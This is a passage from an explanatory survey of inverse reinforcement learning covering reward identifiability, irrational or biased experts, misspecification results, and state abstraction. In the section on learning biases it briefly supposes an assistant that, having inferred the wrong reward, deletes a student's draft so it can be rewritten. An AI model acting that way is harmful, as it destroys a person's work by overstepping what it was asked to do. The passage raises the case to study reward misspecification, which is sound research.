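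This is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where I is the identity matrix and each T holds the transition probabilities for that action. They then stack the results for all actions into one matrix. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (its number of linearly independent rows) is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

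In the corridor the required rank is 11. Two experts with the same discount factor in identical corridors give a rank of only 6, so the second expert adds no information about the reward. If their discount factors differ, the rank rises to 11, which removes the ambiguity.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on problems where they knew the true reward. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 cells, they could recover the reward up to a constant from either two experts whose moves went astray to different degrees or two experts with different discount factors.

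But some rewards can't be identified however many experts we observe. Suppose the expert enjoys sunshine. The expert can't influence the weather, so a bonus for every sunny step never changes a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable whenever the state includes something that, like the weather, changes entirely on its own.

A learner may not need to identify the reward. In one test, a random wind pushed each expert around a grid. After the learner had observed four experts with different winds, further experts revealed nothing more about the reward. Many rewards still fitted, but all of them gave the right policy for any other distribution of wind. In general, a reward that fits the observed experts is safe to use in a new environment if an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Otherwise, at least one of the rewards that fit will give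 a worse policy there.

Prior knowledge about the reward can also make it recoverable. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity varied on its own, and the rank for two experts was 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities: the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment. Because these were the correct quantities, the assumption let them recover the reward exactly, rather than only up to a constant.

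All these results assume that the experts share a reward, which is a strong assumption about two different people. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead watching one expert whose environment changes over time. The conditions must also differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that if they are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies or transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward.

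### People who act alike and want different things

Even a perfectly identified reward may leave out something important about what a person wants. Imagine two managers of a nature park. Ana thinks only one thing ultimately matters, but she isn't sure what. She gives a 70% chance to wildlife and a 30% chance to visitors' enjoyment. Ben is sure that both matter, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

One plan scores 10 for wildlife and 2 for visitors, and another scores 6 for wildlife and 9 for visitors. For Ana, the first plan has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the second has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. Ben's sums are identical. The two managers will make the same choice here and in every similar case, whatever the environment, because they maximise the same function.

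But Ana and Ben would want different things from an assistant. If a good argument would convince Ana that only visitors matter, she would want the second plan, which scores 9 for visitors instead of 2, while Ben would still want the first. An assistant that has learned only the shared function will help Ben but may not help Ana.

Ana, however, has a reason to look for arguments about what matters, and Ben has none, so their behaviour differs as soon as such arguments are available. An assistant could also present an argument and see whether either of them changes course, or learn enough about how Ana thinks to predict her response. The difficulty is therefore greatest for a system that only watches, and for questions on which the person can't yet learn anything new. On those questions, the recordings may not show any difference between Ana and Ben.

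### Several intentions at once

Models with several intentions add ambiguity, because each intention has its own reward and each reward can change in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal. In the mouse labyrinth with 127 nodes, a single reward that can depend on the action leaves 127 numbers undetermined even if the animal's policy is known perfectly, and three such rewards leave 381.

The learner also has to work out which intention was behind each action. Suppose an expert walks from cell 1 to cell 6, and each step aims for a subgoal somewhere ahead. The first step fits any of five subgoals, the second fits any of four, and the last fits only cell 6. There are therefore 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign subgoals to the five steps, and all of them explain the walk perfectly. Only one uses the same subgoal throughout. A model whose prior favours few subgoals will choose that one because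 of the prior, not because of anything in the walk.

The model of Šošić and colleagues can reproduce any optimal policy if it has one subgoal for every state. This flexibility is a weakness for anyone who wants to know the expert's aims.

In the corridor, each end cell allows two movements and each of the other four allows three, so there are 2 × 3⁴ × 2 = 324 ways to fix one movement per cell. A single subgoal can explain only 6 of these, so behaviour that matches one of the 6 is real evidence of a goal. With a separate subgoal for each cell, the model can explain all 324, including an expert who always steps right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, and so paces back and forth forever. No reward that depends only on the cell would make both steps strictly better than staying put, but the model fits this behaviour perfectly by placing a subgoal in each of the two cells. A good fit with many subgoals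 is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

Watching the expert in several environments is also harder to use here, because the method requires knowing which demonstrations share a reward. That is one of the things a model with several intentions is used to infer.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Researchers can't check a reward inferred from a person's or animal's behaviour against the true one, but they can do so with a language model if they choose the reward used to train it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They took the reward from a toxicity classifier, then tried to recover it from what the models wrote.

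Their method is a version of maximum margin IRL. It looks for a reward that scores text from the trained model higher than text from the same model before training. The reward is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, so the method only has to learn the weights.

The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table shows the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

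| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| With the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| With the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| With a reward recovered from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour. The quality of the recovered reward also depends heavily on the expert. In the last row, where the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified sentences no better than chance, and using it made a new model more toxic than before.

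These figures do not show that the method found the true reward. The accuracy measures agreement with the toxicity labels, and the recovered rewards scored slightly higher than the true reward, so they must be different functions. Joselowitz and colleagues compared the two rewards directly in a simpler trial with one-adjective sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 means identical order.

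The task was also easier than finding an unknown aim, because the researchers knew that the reward concerned toxicity. They contrasted toxic with non-toxic text. A learner without that knowledge would have to discover which of the many differences between the two sets of text the reward concerned.

The experiment produced several different rewards because the data did not determine which one was right, an example of partial identifiability. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of learning, and they present eight that all classified well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.80. Some of these mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength, because it reflects the range of human preferences and lets a developer choose. But the models had been trained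 on one classifier, so the differences between the eight rewards can't have come from differences between people.

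## What goes wrong when the expert is not rational?

Real people underestimate how long a job will take and put off work they care about. If the learner doesn't know how an expert turns aims into actions, the reward is far more ambiguous than with a rational expert, and watching the expert in more environments may not help.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, p(R). In the corridor, very different pairs lead the expert to walk to cell 4 and stay there:

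| Planner | Reward | How a robot could help |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the best actions | 1 in cell 4 | bring the coffee closer |
| chooses the worst actions | −1 in cell 4 | take the coffee away |
| follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | no action is better than another |

The expert in the second row hates coffee but always does the opposite of what would help it avoid coffee. Changing the layout cannot distinguish this expert from the coffee lover. If someone locks the door between cells 3 and 4 and opens a passage from cell 1 to cell 6, both take the long way round, because the reversed reward and the reversed planner cancel out in every environment. This test could rule out the habit if it were only a list of moves for the old layout, but a planner can contain a separate habit for every layout.

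A robot that acts on a guess can therefore do a lot of harm. Suppose it starts in cell 3 and acts on the expert's behalf. If the expert loves coffee, the robot's plan is worth some amount x between 0 and 9, which is 9 − x less than the best plan. If the expert hates coffee, the same plan is x worse than staying away. The two losses add up to 9, so one of them is at least 4.5. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general version that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

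### Why simplicity does not settle it

A person who reliably does the opposite of what they want seems a contrived explanation, so a learner might prefer the simplest pair that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their proof that simplicity does not exclude the odd pairs has three steps:

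1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Running p on R produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce the habit pair: "ignore the reward and follow this policy", with a reward of 0.
3. The habit pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

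In symbols, K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is a small constant. The same argument works for a short-sighted planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for each of the expert's usual actions. The perverse pair is even easier to produce, because two minus signs turn the program for the coffee lover into one for the coffee hater.

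The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, so the theorem covers only languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the habit pair. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, so simplicity alone still cannot determine whether the expert wants the coffee or wants to avoid it.

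### What would settle it

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Since behaviour alone does not determine these judgements, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a machine would need only a few of them.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain how modest assumptions can rule out the perverse planner. It isn't enough to assume that the expert plans in the same way in similar tasks, because the expert could be perverse in all of them. But the perverse planner no longer fits if the learner also assumes that the expert is close to optimal. Knowing the reward in a few tasks has a similar effect. A learner that knows the expert likes tea and sees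 the expert walk to the tea machine can infer that the expert isn't perverse about tea, and probably not about coffee.

A learner could also look for evidence beyond actions, for instance by asking the expert. But answering is behaviour too, so it helps only if the learner assumes people mostly mean what they say. Evidence about the mental process behind an action raises a similar problem. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind, and philosophers and neuroscientists could disagree about that even if they had measured it.

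### Wrong assumptions about what the expert knew

In practice, researchers usually assume that the expert is noisily optimal. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways in which such an assumption can be misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how the expert really chooses:

- Abilities: if the learner thinks that a person could have done something that was in fact impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to do it.
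- Information: someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew this may infer that they wanted a walk.
- Plans: someone reads course notes online every evening to pass an exam. If the records don't include the exam, the learner may infer that they enjoy reading course notes.

In their worked example of procrastination, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing gives her a reward of −1 on the day she does it, and the finished paper gives her a reward of R, slightly less the later she finishes. She waits eight days and writes it on the ninth.

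Alice's delay is puzzling if she discounts the future by a constant factor γ per day. If we ignore the small penalty for lateness and assume that the reward arrives one day after the work, writing the paper d days from now is worth γᵈ(γR − 1) to her. She should write today if γR − 1 is positive and never write if it is negative, but she should not wait eight days and then write in either case.

Psychologists find that people often discount hyperbolically instead, so that something d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full amount. Let k = 1 and R = 2.5, so the paper is worth two and a half times the effort. Writing today is then worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25, and writing tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33. Tomorrow looks better, so Alice waits. The next day the numbers are the same, so she waits again. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer without missing the deadline, and 0.25 is better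 than nothing, so she writes.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's choices. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had put off the paper for six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finished the paper on the last day, this learner treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of R ended up little higher than before it had seen any of her choices. The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and inferred R, the noise and the strength of the discounting together. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

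Checking a learner's predictions may not reveal such a mistake. If someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, a learner that infers they enjoy boring jobs predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A learner that correctly infers the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may score lower.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when the usual behavioural models are robust to misspecification. They consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one model while the expert follows another. The assumed model is robust if the learned reward is always equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. Under one, the rewards have the same best policies, and under the other, they rank all policies in the same order.

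| Assumed expert | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | the wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | the wrong strength of the randomness bonus |

The Boltzmann model therefore works despite many kinds of mistakes. If the expert in the corridor makes mistakes in an unusual pattern but still takes the best step most often in every cell, the learner will find the best policy. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because on eight of the nine days she reliably does the wrong thing.

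With any of the three models, a learner can infer the wrong values if it assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a tea machine in cell 1 gives the expert a reward of 0.7 for each step spent there, compared with 1 for the coffee in cell 4. An optimal expert in cell 1 stays with the tea if its reward is more than γ². The expert's discount factor is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.64 and the expert stays. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates a threshold of 0.81 and concludes that the tea's reward is higher than 0.81. If a robot then has to choose between a certain cup of tea and a 75% chance of coffee, it picks the tea, although the expert would prefer the gamble.

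The same applies to a wrong transition model. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising, since researchers usually choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. But the proof requires the best policies under the learned reward to be exactly right, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined partial errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 in cell 4 are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 lead to the same behaviour. Their measure removes differences that come from potential shaping or S′-redistribution, scales both rewards to the same size and compares what remains.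 It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies alike. Even by this more forgiving standard, they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward.

### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic, although its first theorem is also negative. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they construct an expert who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but from whom the learner infers a reward with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

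In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Some people do best with low numbers and others with high ones. This person does best with low numbers but hugely overrates a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that overrating it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the only demonstration falls inside it, a learner that doesn't account for the quirk infers that the person does best with high numbers.

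Such an expert is contrived, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule it out. Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the reward function, and θ̂ for the learner's estimate. They prove that

expected squared error of θ̂ ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the expert visits. D is 0 if the two agree. The constant c is larger when the action probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

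The theorem assumes that a single value of θ fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Many ordinary choices have this property, but Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a nine-cell grid, where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

They also derive limits on D for particular biases, but these can be very loose. If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.9 in the corridor and the expert's is 0.8, their limit on D is 30. With the Boltzmann rule from earlier, the actual divergence in cell 4 is about 0.001. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens in practice.

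In three of the test environments, the expert moved around an 8-by-4 grid, where 30% of moves went astray. A distant goal had a reward of 3, a closer waypoint had a reward of 1, and lava trapped any expert that entered it. The learner knew all of this except the goal's reward. Some simulated experts underestimated how often moves went astray and took dangerous routes. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the learner's model of the expert. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated experts who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly.

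Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a learner that assumed near-perfect play and gradually mixed the human policy into its model of the player. The learner located the landing pad more accurately as the share of the human policy increased, and the researchers saw no sign of a small model error causing a very large reward error.

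This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem, because researchers who improve a model of human behaviour don't know which changes will bring it closer to how people really behave. In the test, the "true" human was a clone trained on pooled recordings, and each change moved the model straight towards that clone.

### Why both findings can hold

Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function, so one bad case breaks it. Hong and colleagues average over many possible sets of demonstrations and consider biases that people plausibly have. Their learner also had to find only one number, the location of the landing pad, so potential shaping couldn't produce a misleading alternative. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the possible rewards can help. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies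 are best.

The assumptions behind the positive theorem are disputed, however. In most real problems, several rewards fit the data equally well, and Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They acknowledge both limitations and warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. In some environments, even a small error in the reward can cause large losses.

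A better model of the expert will therefore probably give a better reward in a narrow task where the designer can describe the reward with a few well-chosen numbers. We have much less reason to expect this when a system tries to learn everything a person wants, because nobody knows in advance which numbers to include.

### Building known biases into the model

Including specific biases in the behavioural model can reduce misspecification. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 and 2016 for agents who are ignorant or inconsistent. Their models cover false beliefs, short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. The researchers used Bayesian inference to estimate the bias and the preferences together, as the second learner did for Alice.

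In the closed café example, allowing for ignorance changes the conclusion. Suppose the learner begins with even odds on whether someone wants a drink or a walk. A person who wants a walk heads for the café with probability 0.2. A person who wants a drink and knows the café is closed goes there with probability 0.01, so a learner that assumes full knowledge favours the walk by 20 to 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the person doesn't know the café is closed, and that someone who wants a drink and doesn't know goes there with probability 0.8. The probability that someone who wants a drink heads for the café is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405, and the learner favours the drink by about 2 to 1.

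The learner still has to consider the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several long nights because he or she underestimated the work. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant optimizing for that inferred reward might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

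If the learner knows the expert's bias, it can sometimes learn more than it would from a rational expert. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a task with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational expert stays away from both, so its behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimistic expert takes the risk and heads for the larger one. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

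### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the expert's planner. They simulated experts with five kinds of bias on small navigation tasks. Two of the experts discounted hyperbolically. One walked towards a small reward, gave in to temptation and stayed there, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Of the other three, one was overconfident, one underconfident and one short-sighted.

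The planner was a neural network with a structure based on a standard planning calculation. When the learner knew the rewards in some of the tasks, the method had two steps:

1. Train the network on those tasks to predict the expert's policy from the reward.
2. For each new task, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the expert's.

When no rewards were known, Shah and colleagues' method learned the planner and the rewards together and kept the planner close to optimal. Learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit, even in tasks where the learner had known rewards to train on. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists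 already know about biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by training a network to go directly from behaviour to reward, without learning a planner. Each training task includes examples of someone's behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. Given new behaviour, the network predicts the reward of any state. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, it came close to the best possible result for every kind of simulated expert and always did at least as well as the earlier method.

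The method also worked on simulated robot tasks where the demonstrations never achieved the goal. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and place it, but the demonstrations only reached towards the target. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method could learn from an arm that always reached for the mirror image of the target. Consistently wrong behaviour is as informative as correct behaviour if the learner has examples with labelled rewards, which show how the behaviour is wrong and let the learner tell a perverse planner from a good one.

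The method needs many such labels. The next table gives the share of the distance that robots covered when the demonstrations circled the wrong position. With the true reward, robots covered 0.96 of the distance in the reaching task and 0.90 in pick-and-place.

| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 labels per task | Reaching, 10,000 labels | Pick-and-place, 100 labels | Pick-and-place, 10,000 labels |
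|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

If the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the robot sometimes exploited states where the inferred reward was too high. New behaviour also has to come from the same distribution as the training examples. All the demonstrations and labels came from simulations, where the true reward is available. Nobody has access to the true reward for a person's life, so using this method to learn human values would require someone to make a normative assumption about what the labels should be.

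Other recent work is narrower. People often plan with a simplified picture of a task, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer from their actions how attention biases their plans. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses bias in people's comparisons of answers from a language model. A common model of these comparisons is the noisy-choice rule from Bayesian IRL, applied to the rewards of the two answers. The lower the person's assumed reliability, β, the less a comparison counts as evidence about the rewards. Earlier methods lower β for every response to a question that tends to bias people, which also discounts responses from people who avoided the bias. The 2026 paper instead adjusts β for each response.

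### Clusters without a theory of rationality

The clustered local-policy model of Šošić and colleagues avoids this problem because it estimates only the policy, which is the same for the coffee lover, the perverse coffee hater and the person who acts out of habit.

Suppose Alice writes many papers in the same way, and the state records how many days she has left. The model could put the first eight days in one cluster with the rule "wait" and the ninth in another with the rule "write". It would predict her behavior on the next paper well, but it would not show how much the paper matters to her. To infer that, a researcher has to add an assumption about how Alice plans. If the researcher assumes she is noisily optimal, the eight days of waiting will again look like indifference.

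## What does a partition of states tell us about the expert's aims?

A clustered local-policy model is closer to copying an expert than to inferring the expert's aims, because it predicts actions without representing a goal. Unlike a plain copy, it also partitions the states, showing where the expert's behaviour changes and which differences between states don't affect it. The partition gives clues about the expert's aims, but inferring a reward from them requires a behavioural model.

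The number of clusters doesn't show how many aims the expert has. In the corridor, a single aim, getting coffee, explains all three clusters. An expert who goes to cell 4 for coffee on some days and for the view on others has two aims but the same three clusters.

### Moving the coffee machine

Suppose someone moves the coffee machine from cell 4 to cell 2. A robot that follows the clustered policy still goes to cell 4, and if it starts in cell 1, it passes the machine without stopping. A robot that has learned a reward does the same if the reward is for being in cell 4. It finds the machine only if the reward is for being at the machine, wherever that is.

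A policy can also use the machine's position. Its three rules would be "if the machine is to the right, step right", "if it is here, stay", and "if it is to the left, step left". The table shows what a robot in cell 3 does with each kind of policy or reward. In the last column, the machine is still in cell 4, but the door between cells 3 and 4 is locked and a passage joins cells 1 and 6.

| What the robot has learned | Machine moves to cell 2 | Door locks, passage opens |
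|---|---|---|
| a rule for each cell | goes to cell 4 | pushes against the door |
| a rule for each direction of the machine | goes to the machine | pushes against the door |
| a reward for being in cell 4 | goes to cell 4 | takes the passage |
| a reward for being at the machine | goes to the machine | takes the passage |

If the machine moves, the robot's success depends on which features its policy or reward uses, but if the route changes, it depends on whether the robot has a reward it can use to make a new plan.

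The original demonstrations can't show which features matter, because the machine was in cell 4 in all of them. The dashboard light that came on whenever the driver braked posed the same problem. Demonstrations with the machine in different places would help, as long as the designer includes its position in the state. The expert's cell and the machine's cell then have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. The expert steps right in 15 of them, stays in 6 and steps left in 15, so three clusters are still enough. The boundaries now move with the machine, which is good evidence that the expert is responding to it. It isn't evidence that the expert wants coffee, since a technician who services the machine would produce the same partition.

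### What a grouping of states preserves

In computer science, state abstraction means grouping states. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classified groupings by what they preserve. They restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists their five types from finest to coarsest, with the number of groups each gives in the corridor. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

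| States in a group share | Groups in the corridor | Does planning on the groups find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | 6 | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under every policy | 6 | yes | yes |
| the value of every action under the best policy | 6 | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | 6 | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
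| the best action only | 3 | not always | not always |

Cells 1 to 3 share the best action "right", but their values are 7.29, 8.1 and 9, so any grouping that preserves values must put each cell in a separate group. If the expert acts optimally, the clustered local-policy model recovers the coarsest grouping, which discards these differences in value.

Suppose an entrance hall has two doors. Door A leads to cell 1, and going through it earns a reward of 0.5 from a bowl of sweets beside it. Door B leads to cell 3 and has no sweets. Door A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.06 and door B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so door B is better. But because cells 1 and 3 are in the same cluster, a planner that works with clusters treats both doors as leading to the same place and chooses door A for the sweets.

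The clusters can still represent the best policy, which is to take door B and then step right. The error comes from calculating values for whole clusters. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may therefore still work with such a grouping.

Their theorems are about planning and learning with a known reward, but the loss of information affects IRL too. Suppose an IRL method uses the clusters as its states and observes a rational expert taking door B. In the clustered model, the doors differ only in the sweets, so the method infers that the sweets are worth no more than 0 to the expert, when their true reward is 0.5. The expert likes sweets but prefers getting to the coffee sooner, and the clusters have removed the difference in distance that would show this.

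A finer grouping would avoid the mistake, but all four finer types depend on the reward, which IRL is used to infer. Only the coarsest type can be determined from an optimal expert's behaviour alone. Running IRL on the original states and using the partition only for suggestions is therefore safer. A partition learned from a real person also may not meet the theorems' assumptions, because it groups states by what the person does, whether or not that is optimal.

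Walsh and colleagues also studied whether a grouping carries over to new tasks. Their algorithm solves a set of sample tasks and keeps every variable that matters in at least one of them. In their example, a grid task has four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Grouping by the best action keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that alone gives a suboptimal policy in new tasks. Grouping by the best action and its value keeps both coordinates, and planning then finds the best policy.

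These guarantees require many sample tasks. If the coffee machine stood in cell 4 in every one, the algorithm would discard its position as irrelevant.

Even the finer groupings don't suit every purpose. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate grouping conditions for using data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact groupings have little use where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate ones.

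### The expert's picture of the task

A partition may be more useful as evidence of how the expert understands the task than as evidence of the expert's aims. Šošić and colleagues hope to recover the distinctions that an expert with limited senses draws between states. Research on planning has found that people simplify problems before they solve them, which is another reason to want this information.

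Psychologists call such a simplified picture a construal. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe someone waiting to cross the road who is standing in a bike lane without realising it. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle, which is the same mistake as with the closed café.

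Ordinary IRL assumes that the expert plans with the true transition model T. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with T̃, the transition model that the expert has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They also give an upper limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the construal. The limit grows with the size of the rewards, the weight given to future rewards and the difference between T and T̃, but it can be far too high to be informative. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180 for an expert who wrongly believes that one open door is locked, although no two policies can differ in performance by more than 20.

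Their simulations are more informative. Demonstrators walked through three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Solid blocks stood in the way, but some had notches, slightly lighter squares that they could walk through. The four kinds of demonstrator differed in whether they knew about the notches or overlooked them, and in whether they preferred the pink or the yellow goal.

The difficult case was the demonstrator who preferred pink but overlooked the notches. In two of the three mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through a notch, so this demonstrator went to yellow twice and to pink once. IRL without construals confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, because someone who overlooks notches and prefers yellow would have gone to yellow all three times.

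Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. For each demonstrator, participants judged whether the person had realised that they could walk through notches, and whether the person preferred pink to yellow. This is how many got the preference right:

| Demonstrator | Preferred pink | Preferred yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the notches | 99% | 98% |
| Overlooked the notches | 70% | 98% |

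Both demonstrators who overlooked the notches went mostly to yellow, but 70% of participants said the first preferred pink, and only 2% said so of the second. In the peer-reviewed version, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) added a statistical test showing that this difference was highly significant. Participants' judgements of the preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint model and at 0.757 with those of ordinary IRL.

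The study shows that people can take a construal into account, but it gave them a good deal of help. The instructions explained that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches, and that everyone would choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. In ordinary life, an observer has to think of these possibilities unaided. The two correlations (p = 0.029 and 0.242) are also weak evidence, because each is calculated from only four data points, one for each kind of demonstrator.

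The researchers helped the joint model too, by specifying which feature a demonstrator might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a simple built-in list would not be enough. Later work on attention-aware inverse planning has a similar aim.

A partition could help find the missing features. If someone walks around notched and solid blocks in the same way, a clustered model can put the squares beside both kinds of block in one cluster. A researcher could then consider construals that leave out the notches. But the partition alone doesn't show whether the person overlooked the notches or didn't want to use them. To tell which, the learner still has to work out how someone with each combination of beliefs and preferences would act, as the joint model does.

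### When a reward is worth estimating

Estimating a reward takes extra work, and the estimate may be wrong. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked when estimating a reward is better than imitating the expert.

They began with theory. For a clone that differs from the expert on a share ε of the states the expert typically visits, they proved that the expected loss is at most

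2 · Rmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

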